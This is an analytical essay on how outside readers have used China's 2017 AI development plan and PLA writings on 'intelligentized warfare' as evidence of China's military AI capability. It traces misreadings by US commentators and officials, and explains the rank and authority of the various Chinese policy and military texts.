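# Reading China's AI strategy documents and writings on intelligentized warfare as evidence of capability

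## The 2017 plan and the idea of intelligentized warfare

Since 2017, analysts and officials outside China have used two kinds of Chinese text to judge the country's progress in military artificial intelligence (AI). One is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017 with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The other is a literature on "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), in which Chinese officers and defence scholars describe a future form of war where AI shapes command, weapons and operations. Many of these writers belong to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party and not to the State Council.

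Outsiders turn to published texts partly because other evidence is scarce. In *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a study for the German research institute SWP, Wirth (2025) points out that the PLA has no experience of twenty-first-century combat and that many of its key documents remain classified.

### The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan

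The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. In a cover notice, it told provincial governments, ministries and its own subordinate bodies to carry the plan out. The Chinese original runs to roughly 20,000 characters. DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), within two weeks.

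The plan has six parts. The first assesses where China stands. It claims that China ranked second in the world in scientific papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition, but acknowledges that China lacked major original results and trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The second part sets out principles and dated goals. The third, by far the longest, lists tasks. The last three are shorter and cover funding and research bases; supporting measures such as laws, standards and training; and the bodies that will run the programme.

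The plan sets goals in three steps, each with a figure in yuan (RMB) for the "core AI industry" and a larger one for the related industries that the core industry was expected to stimulate.

| By | Overall goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with advanced world levels | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
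| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels; China "the world's primary AI innovation center", in DigiChina's wording | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

For the core industry, these numbers imply growth of about 20 percent a year throughout the 2020s. They are the State Council's targets for the size of the industry, not for government spending, and the plan contains no budget. They don't show whether China reached that size. The plan also calls for ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, a first set of AI laws by 2025 and a fuller one by 2030.

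Most of the plan's tasks are civilian. The plan calls for research on eight families of basic theory, including swarm intelligence (many people or machines solving a problem together) and brain-inspired computing. It also calls for AI in factories, farms, warehouses, banks, homes, schools, hospitals, courts, traffic control and elderly care. A separate passage covers policing and surveillance. Other tasks concern 5G networks, supercomputers, new university departments and recruiting scientists from abroad.

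In the opening part of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, several of DigiChina's translators (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) compared the plan to a child's list for Santa, with many wishes and little on how to grant them. They judged that some phrases were there to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. But they still took the plan seriously, arguing that officials use real political capital to draft such a document and that considerable resources would follow. They read military modernization as one aim among others, alongside containing the health costs of an ageing population and running transport in very large cities.

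Ministries then turned the broad goals into narrower instructions. The industry ministry, for instance, issued a three-year action plan running to 2020. According to the introduction to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the action plan was one of several documents that fleshed out the State Council's plan, and it included some concrete metrics for measuring progress.

### What the plan contains on military matters

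One of the six groups of tasks in the plan's third part, "Strengthen military-civilian integration in the AI domain", concerns the armed forces. Its Chinese text is five sentences long and has fewer than 300 characters, between one and two percent of the plan.

The heading refers to a wider policy that English-language writers usually call military-civil fusion, in which civilian and military bodies share technology, people and facilities. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University summarises one city's 2018 programme in *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*. The summary describes military-civil fusion as an attempt to build a defence industry on American lines, in which private companies supply the military with advanced technology and also find commercial uses for military inventions.

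In the five sentences, the State Council asked for regular channels of communication between research institutes, universities, companies and defence manufacturers. It also wanted common technical standards, civilian researchers working on major defence projects, and AI technology moving in both directions between military and civilian users. In the only clause on military use, it wanted new-generation AI to give strong support to command and decision-making, military simulation and defence equipment. ("Military simulation" here translates 军事推演, which covers working through a possible battle in advance, as in a war game. DigiChina translated it as "military deduction", which is obscure in English.) The clause contains no dates or quantities and mentions no weapons.

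National defence also comes up in about eight other passages, most of them a few words long. The plan's guiding idea mentions it alongside the economy and society. It comes last in a list of fields where AI should be in wide use by 2025, after manufacturing, medicine, cities and agriculture, and it appears again in the goals for 2030. Other passages call for raising "national defense strength" through AI, opening research platforms to both military and civilian users, and ensuring that new digital infrastructure meets defence needs.

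Neither the phrase "intelligentized warfare" nor the PLA's name appears in the plan. Its final part assigns implementation to a leading group on science and technology reform and to the Ministry of Science and Technology, and lists no military body. To learn the PLA's own ideas about AI, one has to read what the PLA and the Party leadership have published.

### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

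The PLA describes its modernization as a sequence of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan of CNA, an American research organisation, explain the sequence in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a survey of 52 articles that Chinese media published between October 2017 and December 2020. In their account, mechanized warfare replaced human strength with machines, and success depended on how far and fast a tank, ship or aircraft could travel and how much its ammunition could destroy. Informatized warfare emphasizes the networks that join such platforms into one system, and an army wins by gathering information and denying it to the enemy. Intelligentized warfare continues the process with AI and autonomous machines.

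Mechanization gives an artillery unit, for example, self-propelled guns. Informatization links the guns to a drone so the crew can fire at targets it cannot see. With intelligentization, software would pick the target out of the drone's video and propose which gun should fire. In time, the drone and perhaps the gun would operate without a crew.

During the Mao era, Chinese strategy rested on "people's war", a long struggle that drew a stronger invader deep into Chinese territory. The American performance in the 1991 Gulf War led the PLA to focus on high technology and, in the 2000s, on information systems, according to a 2019 commentary by Masaaki Yatsuzuka for NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry. Yatsuzuka found the phrase "intelligent warfare" in Chinese academic papers and newspapers from about 2017.

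The idea of intelligentized warfare entered official language in stages. On 18 October 2017, three months after the State Council released its AI plan, Xi Jinping told the Party's national congress that the PLA would speed up "military intelligentization". Xi leads the Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. In July 2019 the government's defence white paper described war as moving towards informatized warfare, with intelligent warfare "on the horizon".

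The PLA's formal guidelines changed a year later. Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* (2020), an issue of a newsletter on Chinese policy, traces the change from Xi's speech to the Politburo in July 2020 to the Party's proposal for the next five-year plan, published that November. The proposal called for the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Mechanization had been the goal since the 1950s and informatization since the 1990s, so this was the first such addition in more than two decades. Ahmad (2025) notes that in March 2023 Xi still called on the military to make progress on all three simultaneously.

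Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, wrote in the *People's Daily* in November 2020 that mechanization is the base, informatization leads, and intelligentization gives the direction. The PLA is therefore not supposed to finish one before starting the next. On the day Xu's article appeared, the defence ministry declared that the PLA had "basically" achieved mechanization but made no such announcement about informatization. Earlier that month, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences had written that the force's intelligent development had only just started and that its mechanization and informatization were still insufficient.

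Of the target dates for this effort, only 2020 also appears in the State Council's plan. Wirth lists three steps towards what the Party calls a "world-class military": mechanized ground forces and better information technology by 2020, complete modernization by 2035, and world-class status by 2049.

### What the PLA's writers mean by the term

"Intelligentization" (智能化) is a general term, which the State Council's 2017 plan applies to factories and courtrooms. Pollpeter and Kerrigan distinguish two common forms of it in military writing, though they note that authors often use them together. "Military intelligentization" covers applying AI to military purposes of every kind, including training and logistics. "Intelligent warfare", which others translate as "intelligentized warfare", refers more narrowly to how forces would use AI in fighting.

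Most of the articles they surveyed don't define intelligent warfare, and they found no agreement among PLA researchers on a definition. They did find three recurring features: AI and autonomous systems are the basis of this kind of war; AI takes over functions that people used to perform, whereas informatized systems only assisted them; and AI spreads into every military activity, from command and intelligence to supply. The articles also often describe data, algorithms and computing power as things an army must have before it can fight this way, and 31 of the 52 deal with at least one of them.

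Individual definitions show that the term is loosely defined. Li Minghai, an associate professor at the PLA's National Defense University whom the NIDS commentary quotes, described intelligent warfare as integrated war on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in the electromagnetic, cyber and "intellectual" domains, fought with intelligent weapons that run on the Internet of Things (networks of connected devices). His definition does not mention AI by name. In 2021, the US Department of Defense defined the term as China's concept of future war based on disruptive technologies in general, AI chief among them, in a passage reproduced in CFR's *DOD’s 2021 China Military Power Report*.

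*How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) reports that PLA theorists place the contest in physical space under mechanization, in information space under informatization, and in a "cognitive space" under intelligentization, where the side that thinks and decides better has the advantage. An article in the *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, called for more practical steps. In the passage translated by Pekingnology, it proposed that unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles move gradually from direct human operation, through assisted and authorized modes, to full autonomy, and that older equipment be refitted to work beside crewed machines.

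### The kinds of text that carry the idea

The Party and the government issue the shortest and most formal statements, in congress reports, proposals for five-year plans and defence white papers, which may give intelligentization no more than a phrase. Military academies publish longer works, such as the National Defense University's 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*. The book is available in English through the China Aerospace Studies Institute's translation series, *In Their Own Words*, whose editors call it a "capstone document" on current Chinese military strategy.

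Newspaper articles by officers and scholars supply much of the detail that foreign readers quote. In the CNA survey, 69 percent of the articles came from the *PLA Daily* and the rest from five other outlets, including *Study Times* and *China Youth Daily*. Over a quarter of all the articles had authors from the Academy of Military Sciences. Officers also write for specialist journals, where Wang Peng, a vice chief of staff of the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, argued in 2019 that forces must fight for "control of intelligence" as they do for control of the sea and the air. A few officers write in English. One of them, Colonel Liu Xiaoguang, presents intelligentization as the stage of human civilization that follows mechanization and informatization, a far larger claim than any in the defence white paper.

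Some of the most important texts are not public. The PLA bases its doctrine, unit structure and training on a military strategic guideline that it does not publish.

### Capability and intent

These writings can be read for evidence of capability or of intent. Capability is what a force can do now, with systems it has fielded and people trained to use them, while intent is what leaders mean to build or do. Texts about the future bear more directly on intent. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warned that the articles they surveyed, which appeared in newspapers rather than research journals, might not reflect the AI technologies that the PLA was actually developing or deploying.

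The 2017 plan's clause on command and decision-making shows that China's cabinet wanted AI to help commanders decide. It doesn't show whether a PLA headquarters could use AI in this way, because the plan could have included the same wording whether or not the capability existed. Judging capability would require knowing whether engineers had built the software, whether the PLA had installed it, whether staff officers had trained on it, and whether its advice held up in an exercise.

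## How Western analysts and officials have used the texts since 2017

### Schmidt's forecast

In November 2017, less than four months after the State Council released its AI plan, Eric Schmidt took questions at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Schmidt was then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. Asked about China, he said he had read the country's new AI strategy and that it was "pretty simple" (Schmidt, 2017, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*). He said that by 2020 the Chinese would have "caught up", by 2025 they would be "better than us", and by 2030 they would "dominate the industries of AI". He stressed that the Chinese government itself had said this.

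The plan's wording is weaker than Schmidt's. In DigiChina's translation, the three dated goals never mention the United States, and the 2025 goal is for only "some technologies and applications" to lead the world. Schmidt dropped the "some", named the United States as the country to beat, and presented the government's targets as a prediction, an easy mistake to make because the translated plan uses "will" so often. His word "dominate" has more support in the plan, since the goals for 2030 include "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology".

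Chinese outlets also differed over how much the plan promised. The day after its release, Wang (2017) wrote in *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030*, an English-language article for the state broadcaster CGTN, that Chinese companies and laboratories should match "leading countries like the US" by 2020. The State Council's own English notice, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), described the 2030 goal as becoming only "a global innovation center in this field".

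Schmidt's own forecast was milder than his summary of the plan. When an audience member asked how likely the United States was to remain dominant in five years, he said he assumed that the American lead would last that long and that the two countries might then be at about the same level. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. His forecast put parity in 2022 at the earliest, two years later than the date he had just read out.

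The milder forecast was not widely repeated. Later in the same session, a State Department official attributed to Schmidt the claim that China would be "ahead of us by 2020", and Schmidt did not correct it. Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), presented his paraphrase of the plan as his own prediction. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Google: China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence*, attributed the ambition to China's armed forces, and the story listed overtaking the United States by 2020 among the Chinese government's stated goals. A month later, a commentary on the website of the think tank CNAS, *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), described the plan as announcing that China would lead the world in AI technology by 2025.

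Schmidt concluded from his reading that the United States needed a national AI strategy, more federal money for basic research, and visas for foreign computer scientists, including Iranians. Three years later he was still arguing for research money, but on a longer timetable. Vanian (2020), in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, quoted him saying that Americans might look back "in 10 or 20 years" and ask how they had missed what was happening.

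### Reports for Washington, 2019 to 2024

Gregory Allen worked from many more Chinese sources and discussed them with people in China. On four trips there in the second half of 2018, he met diplomats, heads of military research organisations and company executives. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (CNAS, 2019) sets out his conclusions. Besides the 2017 plan, he drew on the 2015 industrial policy Made in China 2025, Xi Jinping's remarks to a Politburo study session on AI, white papers, and speeches at a defence forum in Beijing. At that forum, Zeng Yi, an executive at the arms manufacturer NORINCO, predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025.

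Allen inferred that China's leaders regard AI as critical to future military and economic power, and that most of them see wider military use as inevitable. He also concluded that by mid-2018 the leadership thought China had already met its 2020 goal of joining the first rank internationally. His main evidence for this was a Tsinghua University report describing a race of "two giants", which is a rather indirect guide to what the leadership believed. Allen agreed that China was in the first rank, but he wrote at length about its weaknesses in top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors.

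He urged American policymakers to translate and study Chinese publications as thoroughly as Chinese officials study American ones. He also advised them to focus on American competitiveness, because they have more control over it than over China's.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and national security, delivered its final report in March 2021. Schmidt chaired the commission, whose 15 members also included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). In the report's opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. They took seriously its "ambition to surpass the United States" within a decade, close to the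 plan's date of 2030, but cited no Chinese text as evidence of that ambition.

The commission's main warning, in the *Final Report Executive Summary*, was that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in the next decade "if current trends do not change". The Axios headline changed this possibility to "will dominate" and presented American investment as the only trend that could prevent it.

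The commission's recommendations were much larger than Allen's. Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion for AI research and development, which they called a "modest down payment", and perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip manufacturing. They also wanted a White House council on technology, a new academy to train digital staff for government, and an "AI-ready" Pentagon by 2025. But the commission warned that dramatic steps to sever research and business ties with China "could be costly for Americans", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*.

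The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese military power draw on the PLA's writings and the Party's statements about its forces. Congress requires these reports, which describe the PLA but make no recommendations. Inside Quantum Technology's *China Moving Toward New 'Intelligentized' Approach to Warfare Says Pentagon* summarises the September 2020 edition. In that edition, the Pentagon wrote that China saw AI, cloud computing, quantum information and unmanned systems as driving a shift towards "intelligentized" warfare, and that Chinese leaders expected this shift to bring a revolution in military affairs. The passage describes what Chinese leaders believe rather than what the PLA has fielded.

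In the 2021 edition, as quoted by CFR, the Pentagon wrote that the Party had announced a new milestone for 2027, "broadly understood" as modernizing the PLA's capabilities so that they work as one network for intelligentized warfare. The Pentagon added that the 2027 goals, "if realized", could give Beijing more credible military options against Taiwan. "If realized" marks the goals as targets, and "broadly understood" shows that the Pentagon was interpreting a short announcement. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, the PLA has not released official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, so analysts have had to work from thousands of commentaries, think-tank reports and journal articles.

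The trade press was less careful with this material. *China's AI revolution threatens US*, from Shephard Media, presented Elsa Kania's 2017 study of PLA writings as a warning that China's AI could "effectively destroy the American military by 2030".

The boldest official recommendation came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that reports to Congress. In its November 2024 annual report, it urged Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. The proposal went well beyond the 2017 plan, whose goals concern industries, research and applications.

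### Cautious readers of the same plan

Specialists in Chinese policy argued for a more restrained reading of the same document. DigiChina's translators introduced it as "aspirational". Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, and that the bureaucracy was only then "lurching into motion". On this account, the plan came after much of the progress that foreign readers credited to it.

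Chinese officials also supplied material for the cautious case. In a Xinhua interview that the news site Huanqiu carried in Chinese, Wang Zhigang, then vice minister of science and technology, explained the three-step goals and conceded that China had far too few top AI specialists. According to the Tsinghua report that Allen used, the United States had 28,536 people in the AI field at the end of 2017 and China had 18,232, a ratio of about three to two. Among top specialists the gap was wider, at 5,518 to 977, or well over five to one. Yet the same report ranked China first in the world for AI papers, highly cited papers, patents and venture capital, so a reader could quote it accurately to show China either behind or ahead.

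The talent figures also left open how far behind China was. Allen reports that the investor Kai-Fu Lee thought AI had entered an age of implementation, when many good engineers matter more than a few brilliant ones. Many of the people Allen met in China disagreed and expected the talent shortage to hold the country back.

Jeffrey Ding tried to measure China's AI capability separately from its ambition. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in March 2018, he worked from his own translations of Chinese policy texts and set out to correct several misconceptions about them. He also compiled metrics of China's position and built an index from them. An index has the advantage of not depending on a government's promises, so China's score would have been the same if the State Council had set its goal of world leadership for 2050 instead of 2030.

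Ding's index describes 2018, so it can serve as a check on what Schmidt and others were claiming about China's position at the time. It can't show whether China later met its goals for 2020 or 2025, or what the balance is today. It also measures a country's AI in general, so China's score doesn't show whether the PLA could use the technology.

### The leapfrog claim, from Beijing to the Pentagon

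The claim that China sees AI as a chance to leapfrog the United States militarily, by skipping a generation of weapons instead of catching up with it, has changed as readers have passed it on.

The Chinese sentence closes the first part of the 2017 plan, just after the State Council admits that China still lags behind developed countries. In it, the State Council calls on China to seize a "major historic opportunity" in AI. It then lists aims that include leading new trends and working to "serve economic and social development, and support national security", and so bringing about a general rise in national competitiveness and "leapfrog development" (跨越式发展). National security is one of several aims, and the country as a whole is meant to make the leap. DigiChina's August 2017 translation keeps all of this.

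In 2019, Allen dropped the first qualification, writing that the plan identifies AI as a "historic opportunity" for "national security leapfrog technologies". His footnote quotes the plan's sentence but replaces the words about economic and social development with an ellipsis, so the quotation links the opportunity directly to national security. Allen did have better evidence for a military reading. Zeng Yi, an executive at the arms company NORINCO, had said at a conference that AI would bring "a leapfrog development" in military technology, and a Chinese think-tank scholar had told Allen privately that the United States would probably spend too much on maintaining its older systems. But neither Zeng nor the scholar had the authority to commit the State Council.

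Allen also wrote that China would be better placed than the United States to adopt military AI only "if China is correct" about leapfrogging.

In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, spoke at a public conference of the commission that Schmidt chaired. He said that China "believes it can leapfrog our current technology" and go directly to the next generation (*Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*). He named no source, but the passage closely resembles Allen's report. Both quote Xi's remark about the "high ground" in core AI technologies. Both mention exports of advanced drones to the Middle East and future exports of stealth drones, and both describe Chinese investment in "low-cost, long-range, autonomous, and unmanned submarines" in almost identical words. If Esper's staff worked from Allen's report, they left out the four weaknesses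 he listed and his remark that people still flew many of the current drones by remote control. They may also have added a hedge. Allen wrote that Chinese companies were selling armed drones with significant autonomy, whereas Esper spoke of drones "advertised as" fully autonomous.

In the same speech, Esper argued that "we have to get there first" and asked Congress for predictable funding and technology companies for their help. The claim later appeared without reference to any Chinese text. *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense*, a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt also chairs, describes China as using new technology "with the aim of eroding or even leapfrogging" American military strengths.

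The claim may still be true. Chinese officers and arms makers may well think in these terms, and Zeng evidently did. But the attribution is wrong, and people who met the claim in Esper's speech or in Allen's main text would suppose that China's cabinet had adopted a plan to leapfrog American forces. The cabinet had written one sentence about national development, in which security was only one item.

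### Who gains from the race story

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in 2026 by the online AI policy publication Transformer, dates American fears of losing an AI race to the release of the 2017 plan and traces how American companies have used the idea since. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

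Among these companies, Scale AI won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and the data-analysis company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The article also repeats a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded this was "a sales pitch".

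Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". It also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has funded CSET and RAND, two of the research organisations whose influence the article describes. There is strong evidence that companies used the race story, but weaker evidence that the story won them the money, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI. The story could also be true even if companies profited from it.

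The article's most telling detail may be that companies cite the AI race with China to argue both for and against export controls, so the race alone can't decide between the two policies. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on exporting advanced chips to China, to keep it from building powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

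Transformer also uses Chinese documents to argue that the race story misdescribes China. It reports that the government's AI+ Initiative, a later plan for spreading AI through the economy, makes no reference to AGI. Much as Schmidt did in 2017, Transformer infers the government's intentions from a published text, though it reaches the opposite conclusion. It also cites the government's conduct, noting that Beijing has made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would need.

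Defenders of the competitive framing argue largely from what would happen if China led in AI, regardless of what its plans say. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Esper argued in 2019 that armed forces everywhere would use AI in any case, and that the only question was whether authoritarian governments would dominate it. CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) praised the Schmidt commission's report as the start of a national strategy to protect American technological leadership.

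Another argument for competing does not depend on any particular view of China. In his 2017 appearance, Schmidt recalled that the United States built its interstate highways partly to move missiles around, and that the country benefited enormously whether or not the missiles needed them. He said he did not care whether fear or leadership produced the investment. That is a reasonable case for funding research and admitting foreign scientists. It works less well for export controls or autonomous weapons, whose drawbacks are easier to justify if the threat is real. Schmidt later qualified the case for competing in a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, arguing that the United States and China should explore limits on AI capabilities even as they compete, and keep working together where their interests overlap.

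## Working out who is speaking and with what authority

When Mark Esper told an audience in 2019 what "China believes" about AI, he didn't say whom he meant. The Party's Central Committee, the State Council, ministries, city governments, arms companies and military professors all publish on the subject, and most of them can commit only themselves. A text is authoritative when it states the position of the body entitled to decide the matter, so its authority depends on the question. The State Council can direct a ministry to pay for AI research, so its 2017 plan is authoritative on that funding. But the State Council doesn't command the PLA, so the plan's one clause on military use isn't evidence of what the Central Military Commission had decided.

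### Civilian texts, from the Party down to the firm

Because the Party directs the government in China, reports to the Party congress, decisions of the Central Committee, and Xi Jinping's speeches carry the most authority. They tend to cover AI only briefly, but they show how the leadership frames it. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, quotes Xi calling AI an "important strategic handhold" in global technological competition, and takes this as evidence that Xi thinks in terms of great-power rivalry.

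State Council documents come next and apply across the whole government. Ministries then write narrower plans, such as the one the industry ministry issued in December 2017. According to The Diplomat's *China’s AI Agenda Advances* (2018), that plan focused on particular products and components, including intelligent sensors and neural-network chips, and on shared test data for the industry. The ministry's plan was a better guide than the State Council's to what officials would be working on in 2018.

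Provinces and cities have their own plans. Shanghai's, for instance, set the goal of becoming a world-leading AI centre by 2030. Such a plan commits only the local government unless a central body joins in. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) describes a case where one did. In November 2018, the Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's municipal government jointly announced the Zhiyuan Action Plan, an AI programme for the capital.

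Companies and scholars have the least authority. The NORINCO executive who forecast the spread of lethal autonomous weapons presumably knew what his company was building, but he also had an interest in selling it and could not decide whether the PLA would buy it.

A document's formal rank is only a first guide to its importance. In August 2025 the State Council issued a policy on its AI+ Initiative. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan ranked this policy as less important than both the 2017 plan and China's 2023 regulation on generative AI. The internet regulator and several ministries issued that regulation, and they rank below the State Council. But companies have to obey the regulation, whereas much of a State Council policy is encouragement.

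### What a State Council plan does inside the government

The central government often uses plans to tell officials what the leadership wants, leaving them to work out the steps. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beijing’s AI Strategy* places the 2017 plan in this tradition.

Rogier Creemers, in his part of a commentary written with colleagues, explained why the 2017 plan was "not a moonshot". The American moon programme had one simple goal, and everyone could see whether the astronauts had landed and come back. Creemers traced the plan's many goals to a habit left over from central planning, in which the leadership identifies a basic tension in society and derives from it layers of smaller problems for officials to solve. In 2017 that tension was between the nation's material needs and its lagging productivity. An earlier drive to put government and the economy online had the same mixture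 of aims. Internet access spread quickly and some companies flourished, but officials neglected security and compatibility.

His comparison with a Santa's list fits with his warning about the political capital behind the plan. In a bureaucracy that works by consensus, getting many agencies to back one text takes effort, and the likely result is a long list with something for each of them. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence of how much the leadership cares about any single item.

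In the same commentary, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the plan as the work of a "waning" Ministry of Science and Technology and its allies, who were using AI to stay relevant. The drafters linked AI to almost every other state science programme. They gave the lead to a coordinating group on science and technology, rather than to a sometimes competing group on cybersecurity, and put a new office for promoting the plan inside the ministry. Two years later, DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* still listed "a bureaucratic maneuver by its authors" among the ways to understand the plan.

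The ministry's interest affects how much weight to put on the plan's account of China's position. A ministry that wants money for research has reason to stress the country's weaknesses as well as the potential gains, so admitting that China lagged in chips and basic theory didn't go against the drafters' interests. This weakens a common reason for trusting the admissions, which is that governments seldom advertise their weaknesses. The admissions may well be accurate, and other evidence from the time supports them.

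In MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), Sheehan traced how the plan works in cities. He contrasted AI with high-speed rail, where central officials planned the network, state-owned companies did most of the building, and the government spent about $360 billion in a decade. In AI, most of the drive came from private companies, and central officials could do little more than describe what they wanted. By Sheehan's count, the strategic objectives that foreigners quoted take up 530 words of the English translation, while the tasks, which range from brain-inspired chips to parcel sorting and smart fisheries, take up 6,704. A mayor can do little with the goal of leading the world by 2030 but can easily find a few tasks that suit the city.

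The Party evaluates and promotes local officials, so once the State Council had endorsed AI, a mayor could stand out by backing it. Sheehan inferred this incentive rather than documenting it, because the Party doesn't publish its criteria for promotion, but he gave concrete examples of what officials did. A police branch in Beijing's Changping district paid 2.75 million yuan (about $437,000) for software that tracks people on security cameras, and a university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI. Sheehan expected large-scale waste and corruption, and thought the approach was better at spreading proven technology than at producing scientific breakthroughs.

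Zeng argues that local governments moved first. According to figures he cites, 14 provinces issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the State Council acted, and all 14 issued more afterwards. Some of the later plans were relabelled old ones, which helped provinces win central support for work they were already doing. Zeng calls the national strategy "a loose slogan" and thinks foreign analysts greatly exaggerate Beijing's ability to steer the country towards a single goal. The count of plans may be too high, since his main example, from Guangdong, is a plan for "intelligent manufacturing", which can include a good deal of ordinary automation. But Jeffrey Ding similarly concluded in his 2018 report for the Future of Humanity Institute that the national plan made official a focus that local governments and companies already had.

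Sheehan and Zeng can both be largely right, because a signal from Beijing can speed up projects that began without it. But the rush of local plans after July 2017 is weak evidence that the State Council had mobilised the country. Better evidence would come from comparing each province's plans before and after that date and counting only what was new. The incentive also varies in strength over time. When the AI+ policy appeared in 2025, Sheehan expected another chain of subsidiary plans, but said one reason it might not work was that local governments were short of money.

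This explains little about the armed forces. In the MacroPolo essay, Sheehan made exceptions for AI chips and military directives, where he saw far more control from the top.

### The hierarchy of military texts

*People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, by Burke, Gunness and two colleagues at RAND, maps how the PLA's ideas about war derive from one another. It places the Party's military theory at the top. This theory combines Marx's thought with that of each Chinese leader from Mao to Xi, and every change of leader requires an update.

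The next level down consists of the strategic guidelines, in which the Central Military Commission defines the kind of war the PLA should prepare for. In 1993 this was local war under "high-tech conditions". The Commission changed the conditions to "informatized" in 2004, and the formula became "informatized local wars" in 2015. The third level consists of operational concepts and doctrine, which connect these principles to how forces would carry out a mission. The Commission and the Academy of Military Sciences are responsible for that level.

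RAND's chart shows ideas and the organizations behind them, but leaves out textbooks and newspapers. A summary of the study in The Strategist's *China military watch* adds the PLA's official media at a lower level, where they help develop concepts and doctrine. On this view, a *PLA Daily* essay may contain early ideas for future doctrine. It may also explain existing doctrine to the troops, or propose ideas that are never adopted, and readers can seldom tell which from the essay alone.

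Like the strategic guidelines, the PLA's joint doctrine is unpublished. In November 2020 the Commission issued its *Guidelines on Joint Operations*, the first new joint doctrine in two decades. An officer on the Commission's Joint Staff described them as binding on all lower-level regulations. Finkelstein (2021), in *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine*, had to rely on 37 articles about the *Guidelines*, and found that most repeated near-identical official language that was superficial by design. A reader can therefore learn little more about what the *Guidelines* contain from all 37 articles than from one.

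| Text | Who issues it | Public? | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party military theory | Party leadership | Largely, in speeches and study guides | The terms in which everyone else has to write |
| Military strategic guidelines | Central Military Commission | Not in recent years | The kind of war the PLA prepares for |
| *Guidelines on Joint Operations* (2020) | Central Military Commission | No | How the services are to fight together |
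| *Science of Military Strategy* (2020) | National Defense University | Yes | What senior officers learn |
| *PLA Daily* essay | Its author, with the editors' approval | Yes | That the view was acceptable |
| Journal article | Its author | Often | What one officer or scholar thinks |

Foreign readers therefore rely mostly on the sources in the lower half of the table, where authors have the most freedom. Using a large sample of journal articles can reduce the influence of any one enthusiast, but the articles are still opinions rather than orders.

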